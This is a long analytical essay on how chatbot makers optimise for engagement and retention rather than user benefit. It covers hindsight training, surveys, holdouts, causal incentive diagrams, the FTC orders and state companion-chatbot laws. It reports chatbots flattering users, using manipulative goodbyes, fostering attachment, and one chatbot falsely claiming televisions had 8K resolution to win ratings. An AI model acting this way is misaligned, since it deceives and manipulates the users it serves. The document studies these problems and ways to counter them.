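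HH was available for less than a week, so it can explain little of the alleged harm. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before HH came out. The release of HH is more relevant as evidence of how OpenAI weighed usage figures against an internal warning. Choosing a version partly because people return to it still does not amount to designing a product to be addictive. A company can make that choice carelessly, believing that people come back because they are satisfied.

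KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in late 2026, families who had lost relatives were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. If the cases require OpenAI to hand over internal documents, the HH test results would be more useful than any public account because they could show how much repeat use rose, which users accounted for the rise, and how the company weighed it against the objections.

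### ChatGPT's measures of success in late 2026

Georgetown Law asked in 2025 which metrics OpenAI had used to approve the April update and what threshold the update had to pass. Neither question has a public answer. What is known comes mostly from leaks. The most pointed claim comes second-hand from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, which summarises a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the later stages of training, to get people to log in daily. Some employees reportedly objected. The Decoder sees ChatGPT's habit of offering several follow-up suggestions as a sign of this focus on engagement, but the evidence is weak because training on raters' preferences can produce the same habit.

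Most published figures count weekly users, which can't show whether people are coming back more often. Early in 2026 Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. From 800 million weekly users in January, that pace would have taken it past a billion within three months. In August, The Information reported that it was still nearing a billion, so growth must have slowed.

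Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI's subscriber cancellation rate remained a challenge, so the company has a financial reason to care whether users return. OpenAI was also planning to shift its focus from consumers to coding tools and business customers, according to CTech's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*. Return visits are probably a better sign of usefulness among those customers than among consumers, because a programmer can check whether yesterday's code ran before deciding to use the tool again.

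## Designs that optimise for user benefit

Most people rate a chatbot before they have seen the results of using it. By contrast, a programmer who runs yesterday's code before reopening a coding tool can judge the tool by its results. A company can bring its optimisation target closer to user benefit by asking for ratings later, asking people what they want to see instead of inferring it from their clicks, or running its tests for longer. It can also keep its existing target and limit what the chatbot may do to pursue it.

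### Asking after the outcome is known

Somebody who has just asked a chatbot which television to buy can only guess whether the television will suit her, and her guess depends partly on what the chatbot told her. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on ratings given at this point rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this in a shopping task:

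1. A language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them.
2. The customer talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the televisions or none.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such encounters and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot's replies in the preferred encounter more likely.

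Ordinary training on ratings leaves out step 3. To compare the two methods, Liang and colleagues scored what each customer actually gained. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable item scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 for a television when an $800 one would have been suitable scores 0.8.

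In the simulations, satisfaction ratings rose steadily for the chatbot trained without hindsight, while customers' real gains fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, ratings and real gains rose together. Two hundred people then played the customer, each with an assigned requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
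|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real gain | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on buyers' choice to return the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have found the two chatbots equally good.

Shopping is an easy case, because the requirement was clear and participants learned the outcome within minutes. It is much harder to simulate whether six months of evening conversations will leave someone less lonely, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. They argue that the simulation needn't be perfect, since its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. But a consistent error would still affect training. If the simulation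 assumed that practising every evening always improves a job interview, the chatbot would learn to suggest it.

A company could avoid this by asking real users. On Friday, it could ask the woman who had an interview on Thursday whether the advice had helped. That takes longer, and many people won't answer. It also gives less protection when the product is a companion chatbot that talks to her every day between giving the advice and asking about it, because those conversations can change how she remembers the advice.

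### Asking what users want on reflection

Many decisions, such as which posts to read, have no clear outcome to wait for, but a platform can still ask people whether they want more posts of that kind. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each person, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet.

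People liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), which is evidence that this ranking does not simply work against users' wishes. But they liked the political tweets it selected less (by 0.18 standard deviations), and those tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations).

Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided most of this problem. Nobody used the re-ranked feeds, so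 the study can't show whether people would have come back to them more or less often.

Large platforms already use survey answers like these. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with academics and staff from seven platforms, five of which were using surveys about individual posts or videos. Platforms can't ask everyone about everything, so they train models to predict the answers. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If the model scores a post one standard deviation above average, people's actual answers will be only about 0.2 standard deviations above average.

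Predictions of users' survey answers can be useful even when they are weak. When Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. It is less certain how such predictions affect whether users return. Cunningham and colleagues write in their abstract that surveys can increase retention, but they add in the body of the paper that only some survey models correlated with retention and that there is no clear public evidence on the question.

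Self-reports can be gamed too. Surveys are somewhat protected from manipulation by users because a platform sends them to a random few, whereas anybody can organise a campaign of likes or complaints. They are less protected from manipulation by the company, because answers depend on wording. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can search for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees say the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Facebook's purpose may have been good, but a company could use the same freedom to pick a flattering measure of user benefit.

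A chatbot's replies can also influence the rating, as the training experiments with simulated users showed. Sending the survey outside the chat and asking about specific events, such as whether a refund arrived, would make the rating harder to influence.

Answers to broad questions also hardly change. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people in 2018 found no difference in general well-being between users with the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and a company would need about 6,300 completed answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05. Workshop participants had more success with narrow aims, such as reducing strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, because a 1%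 change overall may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

#### Telling the system directly

People could also state their preferences without waiting for a survey. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users touch the existing controls, apart from following accounts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type what they want in ordinary language, such as a request never to see war films. The recommender then ranks items by:

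Usual score + *w* × how well the item matches the request

The weight *w* sets how much the request counts relative to predicted engagement. A large language model would be too slow to judge every item for every request, so the researchers had one judge 220,000 examples in advance and trained a much faster model to imitate its judgements.

Researchers tested the system on 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, who spent eight minutes with it and eight with ordinary filters for genre and decade. Satisfaction with the recommendations averaged 5.7 out of 7 with typed requests and 4.9 without. The share of films participants had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. They marked 16% of films as interesting, compared with 14% when they had only the filters. The paper's abstract says the system improved satisfaction "without reducing engagement", but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest reduction,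 and the researchers didn't measure whether participants came back.

People rarely press the buttons, and typing a request takes more effort than pressing one. But chatbot users are already typing, so telling the chatbot not to ask follow-up questions takes little extra effort.

### Measuring for longer

A company that doesn't want to survey its users can at least wait to see whether a rise in use lasts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, and some also keep a holdout group for six to twelve months.

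Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Based on a one-month test, Facebook would have had reason to remove the checks. Similarly, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-type videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but eventually raised it.

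A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a new version makes each user 2% more active immediately, but raises the share of users who leave each month from 5% to 5.5%. After a week, total use is up by nearly 2%. The gain disappears after about four months, and after a year total use is 4% lower than it would have been. The company could find out sooner by counting departures, but a one-month test would need about 31,000 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

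Slingshot AI tested its prompts on Ash for about 48 hours, and Meta tested its character chatbots for a week. If chatbot users take as long as Facebook's did to tire of low quality, neither test was long enough to detect the effect.

However, longer tests don't always favour the less engaging version. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a feed sorted mostly by time. After ten days their time on the site was down 3%, and it was still falling when the test ended. In a similar experiment in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The less engaging feed wasn't clearly better for people either, since the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook.

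Notifications raise the same problem of timing, because a reminder can bring someone back today but lead them to ignore later ones. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram substantially reduced the number it sent with no decline in engagement. It had previously chosen notifications by how likely people were to tap them, and switched to those with the greatest "incremental impact", meaning those that most changed what people did. This spares users reminders to open an app they would have opened anyway. But the target is still engagement, because the remaining notifications are those most likely to bring in people who would otherwise have stayed away.

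A later system also sent fewer notifications, and Meta (2025) reports higher engagement rates. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more use. If Instagram sends 50 notifications instead of 100 and gets 10 taps instead of 12, the rate rises from 12% to 20% while the number of taps falls.

Holdouts are also slow, and they leave some people with what may be the worse product for months. Even a two-year holdout misses harm that doesn't reduce use.

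### Breaks and defaults

Many apps suggest that people take breaks. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows when this is compatible with the company's interest, though the two seem to conflict. In the paper's model, good recommendations make a user return more often, but using the app wears out her interest, which recovers when she rests. The model uses ecologists' equations for predators and prey, with use as the predator and interest as the prey.

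If the app answers a share *p* of her requests with a suggestion to take a break, the rate at which she makes requests settles at:

(γ/δ) × 1/(1 − *p*) × [1 − (α/β)/(1 − *p*)]

Here α is how fast her habit fades without good recommendations, β is how strongly they reinforce it, γ is how fast her interest recovers and δ is how fast use wears it out. Requests are most frequent when *p* = 1 − 2α/β. If that number is negative, they are most frequent with no breaks.

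Suppose γ/δ = 1 and α/β = 0.25. Without breaks, she makes 0.75 requests per unit of time. The best schedule answers half of her requests with a break. She then makes one request per unit of time, a third more than before, but receives only 0.5 items, a third fewer. If α/β is 0.5 or more, breaks never increase her requests, so the app doesn't suggest any, even if she would like them.

In simulations based on film ratings, the method raised long-term engagement by about 6.0%. A simple rule that suggested a break after a fixed amount of use did almost as well (5.7%), but only when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight; a slightly lower threshold did harm. Both results depend on people behaving as modelled. Saig and Rosenfeld also assume that long-term engagement and well-being are closely linked, the assumption that most needs testing.

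OpenAI has built break reminders into long ChatGPT sessions to help keep time spent "intentional and balanced". The company could easily test them by withholding them from a random group of users, then asking both groups a week later whether they were satisfied with how much time they had spent using ChatGPT.

Users have less reason to resent such measures as paternalistic when they can change the default. An internal Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, reports that 0.72% of people switched on the option to hide like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when Meta switched it on for them. The other 65% were free to switch it off. The 35% may overstate how many people wanted like counts hidden, since some may not have bothered to change the setting.

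### Written rules on engagement and reliance

AI companies also write down how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training, tells Claude not to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's real interest. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

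Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds "real positive value" to their lives and not out of compulsion. This standard is close to the reflective self's judgement in the Kleinberg model and is hard to apply for the same reason, since Claude sees what a user does but usually has to guess what she would endorse. Claude is also meant to avoid guessing too freely, and the constitution describes moralising and paternalism as disrespectful.

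OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The most relevant is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also adds default instructions on supporting human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give a model little help with difficult cases.

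Reliance raises many difficult cases in which defaults can be overridden. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) placed as many instructions as possible at a level that context, including a user's history, could override, partly to avoid paternalism. A lonely man's history of talking until two in the morning could mean that he likes long conversations or that he needs help ending them. This problem is likely to come up often, since the 2026 version adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

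The evidence that written rules change behaviour is mixed. Many models on HumaneBench did better when told to prioritise humane principles, so instructions can affect replies. But OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when it released its sycophantic April 2025 update. Claude Opus 5.5 violated the EUDAIMONIA benchmark's rules about twice as often as Grok 4.7, although Anthropic has a detailed policy on reliance. The benchmark's rules aren't Anthropic's, so this is only a rough test of that policy. OpenAI and Anthropic also admit that their models don't always behave as their written rules describe.

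Anthropic has published evaluations of its efforts to reduce sycophancy in Claude. Comparing successive models can't show how much a written rule contributed, because their data and training methods also change. A company could measure this by training two copies of a model, one with the passage on reliance and one without. The best evidence so far that a limit can work comes from Ash, where the limit on sycophancy was a condition of release and blocked a prompt with acceptable retention.

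### Where benefit and retention rise together

Several changes seem to have benefited both users and the companies. Facebook's checks on clickbait increased activity in the long run, and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-type videos increased watch time. Among chatbots, the prompt meant to make Ash more honest brought more people back the next day. Meta's character chatbots refused fewer harmless requests as use rose, although other changes contributed to that rise. None of these companies published a validated measure of user benefit alongside the gain in use, so the claim that users benefited relies on quality labels or common sense.

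In each of these cases, the company reduced something users could notice and dislike, such as misleading headlines or pointless refusals. Benefit and retention are more likely to conflict when people enjoy what harms them, as many participants who read sycophantic advice did. A longer test won't help if people never find out the advice was bad.

The same distinction helps answer the objection that a responsible company will lose its customers to a more compelling rival. In the shopping study, people rated the two chatbots about equally at first, so the one trained with hindsight would have lost few customers early on and probably kept more once the televisions arrived. A seller that pays for returned goods would have another reason to prefer it. People who use a companion chatbot may never get such a clear result and have nothing to return, so a more compelling rival could keep its advantage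 for years.

The loss of engagement can be large, as the 20% fall in time spent on Facebook's time-sorted feed suggests. OpenAI set a goal of 5% more daily users after its managers worried that a safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with people. But Cunningham and colleagues note that most platforms give substantial weight to quality in their rankings, even though this loses some engagement in the short term. Platforms do this partly because they expect better retention, and partly to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores.

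## Judging a product by its incentives

People choosing a chatbot usually know its category (assistant, companion or wellness app) and what its maker says about it. Both can mislead them about what the company selects for, even if the maker is sincere, as Slingshot AI and OpenAI may have been. Slingshot AI presents Ash as mental-health support and says it isn't building a best friend, yet in every cycle it looked for the prompt that would bring the most people back the next day. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it didn't aim to hold people's attention, but in the same statement it treated people returning daily as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

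Categories also group together products that behave differently, as the farewell study found among companion apps. And one product can fall into two categories. A man who asks ChatGPT about his tax return at noon and confides in it at midnight is using the same model, on the same subscription, first as an assistant and then as a companion.

### From training to behaviour

It is more informative to trace what the company rewards, in roughly the order in which a new version reaches users:

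1. Identify the training signals, such as annotators' choices, users' ratings, continued conversation or completed tasks. Include any reward model that picks among drafts, and the evidence that engineers use when they edit the system prompt.
2. Find the launch metric and the length of the test. Ask whether the company would release a version that did slightly worse on this metric and better on everything else.
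3. Find out who can veto a release, on what grounds, and whether they have ever done so.
4. Work out how revenue changes if a user sends one more message, comes back on one more day, or stays for one more month.
5. Find out what the company rewards its staff for, including the goals it sets for each team.
6. Predict from all this how the product will behave, write the predictions down, and test them.

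Vetoes vary in strength. At Slingshot AI, clinical experts decided which prompts could enter a live test, and they admitted between one and three in each cycle. Zhu and colleagues call this "admissions control", because the experts could reject prompts but did not edit them. During the live tests, a prompt would also be rolled back automatically if Ash followed its crisis protocol less reliably or caused more problems. At OpenAI in April 2025, by contrast, some expert testers said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

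Staff rewards matter even where reviewers have strong veto power, because a veto can stop a bad change but can't give anyone a reason to build a good one. For example, a product manager with a goal of 5% more daily users might think of a change that would help people stop chatting late at night but reduce daily users by 1%. No reviewer would block this change, but the manager has a good reason never to propose it.

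Four situations are especially useful for the last step because products with different targets should behave differently in them. The table gives rough predictions for three targets.

| Situation | Session length | Next-day return | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Adds a question or a teaser | Suggests something to do tomorrow | Stops |
| The user says goodbye | Tries to delay her | Says a warm goodbye and mentions next time | Says goodbye |
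| The user is away | Has little reason to write | Sends reminders | Writes only if a task needs her |
| A human would help more | Keeps discussing the problem | Suggests the human, then asks her to report back | Suggests the human and helps her get in touch |

A product tuned to bring users back may pass the goodbye test, so a better way to detect such tuning is to stop using the product for a while. An auditor could run the same script on several new accounts for a week with notifications on, then stop for a month and record the time and content of each message the product sends. To test whether a chatbot refers users to other people, the auditor could write a script in which the user is going through a divorce and mentions a sister who has been through one, then check whether the chatbot suggests calling her.

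Each script needs repeating because replies vary. If a chatbot does something in one conversation out of ten, 30 runs have a 96% chance of showing it at least once. Writing the predictions down first also matters, because almost any behaviour is easy to explain afterwards. An auditor who already suspects a retention target could read a friendly goodbye as proof of it.

### Which evidence to trust

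Outsiders can rarely complete the first five steps using a single source. The table ranks the kinds of evidence about a company's optimisation target from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slogans and categories | Slingshot AI's "best friend" remark | Any internal target |
| Official statements about metrics | OpenAI's August 2025 statement | How the company weighs one measure against another |
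| Outside tests of behaviour | The farewell study | Why the product behaves as it does |
| Published experiments | Papers from Chai, Meta and Slingshot AI | Unpublished tests and later changes |
| Internal documents and testimony | Facebook's memos on "meaningful social interactions" | Context, especially if one side in a lawsuit chose the documents |
| Outside access to current metrics and launch decisions | An auditor who can read launch reports | Anything outside the agreed scope |

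Internal documents are stronger evidence than published experiments because they can show what a company does when its measures conflict. Slingshot AI's paper shows that the company selected for users returning, but a memo like Facebook's, which said the company wouldn't launch a change that materially reduced its main metric, also shows what a company would refuse to do.

This ranking is only a default. A company's statement deserves more weight when it is awkward for the company, or when the company had no reason to hide the truth. Zhu and colleagues presented higher retention as an achievement, so there is little reason to doubt that it was the target. A company can easily promise not to maximise time spent, although the promise becomes riskier if a court can later compare it with internal emails.

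### Causal diagrams of incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a more careful way to predict a system's behaviour from its target. The method uses a causal influence diagram, which contains a decision the system makes, a utility it is trained to increase, and other variables that affect them. Arrows show which variables directly cause which. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the system has that variable's value when it decides.

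For a chatbot rewarded when the user comes back the next day, a simple diagram has these arrows:

- the user's mood and needs this morning → her message → the chatbot's reply
- the reply → how much of her problem it solves → whether she returns tomorrow
- the reply → how attached she feels tonight → whether she returns tomorrow
- her mood and needs this morning → how attached she feels tonight

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if influencing that variable is a way to get more reward. They prove that this requires a path of arrows in the causal diagram from the system's decision through the variable to the reward. If a user talks to a chatbot in the evening, her mood that morning isn't on such a path, because no reply can change it. The chatbot can benefit from knowing that mood but not from trying to alter it. Her attachment that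 evening and the solution to her problem are both on such paths.

Whether influencing the user's attachment raises her overall chance of returning depends on the size of each effect. Suppose the user with the job interview has a 30% chance of returning tomorrow, plus 10 percentage points if the chatbot fully solves her problem (5 if it half solves it), plus some further points if she feels attached to it. The table shows her chance of returning after three possible replies.

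| Reply | Attachment adds 2 points | Attachment adds 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| A full answer | 40% | 40% |
| Half an answer and an invitation to practise every evening | 37% | 50% |
| A full answer and the same invitation | 42% | 55% |

If the chatbot can make her attached without helping her any less, the third reply is always the most likely to bring her back, however small the effect of attachment. But a full answer may leave her with nothing to practise, which rules out the third reply. The half answer is then the most likely to bring her back only if attachment adds more than five points. A company could therefore tune two products to bring users back and get a helpful chatbot in one case and a manipulative one in the other, depending on how its users respond to attachment.

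The formal definition is based on how the expected reward would change if the decision could affect one variable separately from everything else. In the right-hand column, the best reply gives a 55% chance of return. If her attachment stayed at the level the plain full answer would have produced, the chance would be 40%. The 15-point difference means there is an incentive to influence her attachment.

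The choice of reward determines whether a user's feelings can affect it. If a coding assistant is rewarded when its code passes a fixed set of tests, the user's feelings don't affect the reward. If the reward is the user's own rating of the help, those feelings can affect it, because a user who feels attached to the assistant may rate the same help more highly.

Everitt and colleagues propose a way to remove the incentive for a system that recommends posts to change its users' opinions. Real clicks rise if the system makes people's opinions more extreme and so more predictable, so the designers instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. The model has to predict how a user would have reacted to each post if earlier posts had not influenced them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues in which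 a recommender learned to polarise users early on so that its later recommendations would succeed more consistently.

A chatbot company could try something similar by asking users what they want before a conversation and rewarding replies that help them get it. Before she began, the woman might have said she wanted one good answer by Wednesday. This would be harder than predicting clicks, because people often use a conversation to work out what they want.

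Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limitations. A path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, so the same diagram fits both columns of the table. The person drawing the diagram also has to know which arrows exist, and an auditor who leaves out notifications will miss their effect. A system may also influence something without an incentive to do so. For example, a chatbot rewarded only for working code could still leave a lonely programmer attached to it.

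The analysis applies even if the chatbot has no goals of its own. Slingshot AI tuned Ash by choosing between prompts, so the decision in Ash's diagram is the choice of prompt. If one prompt brings people back by making them more attached, the company will tend to choose it, even if no engineer wanted attachment and the model had no goal of creating it.

### Meta's characters, Ash and ChatGPT

The table applies the procedure to the three products with the best public documentation.

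| | Meta's characters | Ash | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Companions and entertainment | Mental-health support | General assistant |
| Stated aim | Entertainment, social connection and well-being | Support that doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | Helping people do what they came for |
| Documented target | In training, annotators' choice of the more engaging reply; at launch, days active and use per active user | Next-day return, used to choose system prompts | In training, a mix that included correctness, safety and user approval; in April 2025, return rates were among the measures for comparing versions |
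| Guardrails | Automated safety checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe replies) | Clinical review, limits on safety violations and sycophancy, automatic rollback | Safety tests and, since May 2025, a promise to block releases over problems of behaviour |
| Unknowns | Effect on users; targets since 2025; staff rewards | Effect of the new prompts on symptoms; return over months; how revenue depends on use | Current launch metric; weights and thresholds; who can overrule an objection |

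Ash's optimisation target is close to that of Meta's characters, although as a type of product Ash seems to have more in common with a clinic. Both companies chose versions by how much people came back or kept using them. Nie and colleagues state this more openly than the product description does, defining their goal as more "engagement breadth and depth". One of the signals they used to select training examples was a prediction of whether the user would reply within ten minutes.

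The two products differ more clearly in their guardrails than in their targets. Slingshot AI's guardrails for Ash include a limit on sycophancy, whereas a Meta character could pass the company's safety checks and red-teaming and still be clingy. On this evidence, Ash is less likely to flatter people into returning. It may still bring them back for reasons unrelated to getting better, which its guardrails wouldn't detect.

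ChatGPT is the hardest of the three to judge because OpenAI's account of its current measures is short, although more has come out about ChatGPT than about the others. OpenAI argues that its revenue gives it the right incentive, since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul". But as with any subscription, people may also renew out of attachment.

An auditor with these three rows would test each product differently. For Meta's characters, the auditor could predict that they will try to continue a conversation past its natural end, for instance by sending an unrequested image. Ash is unlikely to do this, given its published prompt, so the auditor should look at what it says about the next session. For ChatGPT, it would be more informative to test whether it behaves differently when someone needs company than when they need a fact, because only going to it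 for company could easily become a daily habit.

### What the US regulator asked for

Regulators can demand documents that auditors never see. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Tech Policy Press, *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC said it wanted to know how the companies evaluate the safety of companion chatbots and protect children. The questions in its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) also cover most of the procedure above.

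| Step | What the FTC asked for |
|---|---|
| Training signals | How the company trained, fine-tuned and tested each product, and how it uses system prompts |
| Launch metric | The main measures and thresholds for deployment, and research (including A/B tests) on harm or on how often and how long people chat |
| Veto | The job titles and expertise of whoever approved each version, and why the company rejected any protective measures |
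| Revenue | Monthly revenue by source, and any link the company has drawn between revenue and use |
| Staff rewards | How many people work on engagement and on safety, but not what the company rewards them for |
| Behaviour | Features and plans meant to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors |

The FTC's orders cover any generative AI product that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment, so OpenAI couldn't avoid the questions by calling ChatGPT an assistant. Their definition of a chatbot's output also includes messages sent through other channels to bring the user back, which would cover the reminders in the month-away test.

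The orders ask for daily and monthly active users, as well as the middle and upper end of the range of minutes and sessions per day. The upper end is valuable because averages hide the heaviest users. But the list of monthly figures doesn't include D1 or D30 retention. Dividing daily by monthly users gives a rough substitute. If a product has 300,000 daily users and a million monthly ones, its monthly users are active on 30% of days on average. That figure mixes newcomers with long-time users, so it can't show whether a new version made people come back more.

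The seven companies don't include Slingshot AI, and of the five apps that used manipulative goodbyes in the farewell study, only Character.ai belongs to a company on the list. The public may also learn little from the companies' answers, because the FTC publishes confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form. In September, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on a separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which covers the risks of AI more broadly.

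### State laws on companion chatbots

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Three of the laws that passed differ in how they decide which products to regulate and what to restrict. They are California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026; described here mainly from the text the House passed) and Oregon's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546*. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

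| Law | Which products it covers | What it restricts in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Nothing directly, but known minors must get a break reminder at least every three hours |
| Washington HB 2225 | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship | "Manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Chatbots designed to simulate a relationship | With minors, rewards meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time, and certain responses to a user who wants to leave |

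California's law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, with exceptions such as bots used only for customer service or technical help. The company's optimisation target makes no difference to whether a chatbot is covered. The law's break reminder applies to long sessions, so a teenager who opens a companion app ten times a day for twenty minutes each time might never see one, despite spending over three hours a day with it.

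The law's reporting rules don't cover optimisation targets either. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts. The report must include only this information, so the office can't use it to collect figures on return visits. An earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits with published summaries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

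Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls the Washington and Oregon laws a new generation because they also cover engagement optimisation and design. Washington's law lists eight techniques that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent when they know a user is a minor or aim the chatbot at minors. These include prompting the user to return for emotional support, simulating distress when the user wants to leave, encouraging minors to keep things from their parents, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

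Some of these techniques are visible in a transcript. An auditor who records a chatbot saying it will be lonely without the user has most of the evidence needed. Others depend on purpose, such as excessive praise "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use. Praise looks the same in a transcript whether a company selected for it or the model learned it from its raters, so a plaintiff would need the kind of documents the FTC requested. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* reports that people can sue under the law, which gives them a way to ask for such documents.

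Hunton also reports that the law excludes general virtual assistants. If courts decide that ChatGPT is one, the rules on engagement won't apply to it, even though teenagers also use it for emotional support. A company could then use the same technique in two products and break the law with only one of them.

Oregon's law comes closest to regulating the optimisation target itself. It defines a companion by design features such as remembering earlier sessions to encourage continued use and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. It restricts rewards or affirmations given "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" a minor spends with the chatbot. A company that tunes affirmations for session length would clearly have trouble defending them, but one that tunes them for next-day return could argue that it isn't trying to maximise time. A court would then have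 to decide whether bringing someone back counts as reinforcing behaviour.

Critics think such rules are too vague. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) asks for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. This is a fair objection to a word like "excessive", but rules based only on features are easier to get round. If a law bans chatbots from saying they will be lonely, a company that selects for session length will find another way to prolong sessions, perhaps the hint that kept people talking longest in the farewell study. A rule based on purpose would cover the replacement too, if someone could prove the purpose.

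Ambrose objects that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media regulation, such as age verification and blanket bans, and recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and help for parents. Disclosing optimisation targets would fit these recommendations and reduce the problem of vagueness, because a regulator that knows the launch metric doesn't have to infer a product's purpose from its praise.

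California legislators have since considered wording that avoids the need to prove intent. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of one bill gives a definition of "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires for the primary purpose "or effect" of optimising engagement. An A/B test could establish the effect even if no email mentioned the purpose. But flattery can also reduce use, as Slingshot AI found when its more honest prompt brought more people back, and the definition might not cover such cases. According to the committee's analysis of *SB 1119* (2026), a follow-up to SB 243 on children's safety had passed the state Senate by 39 votes to none when it reached the committee in July 2026.

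### Europe, the social media trials and disclosure

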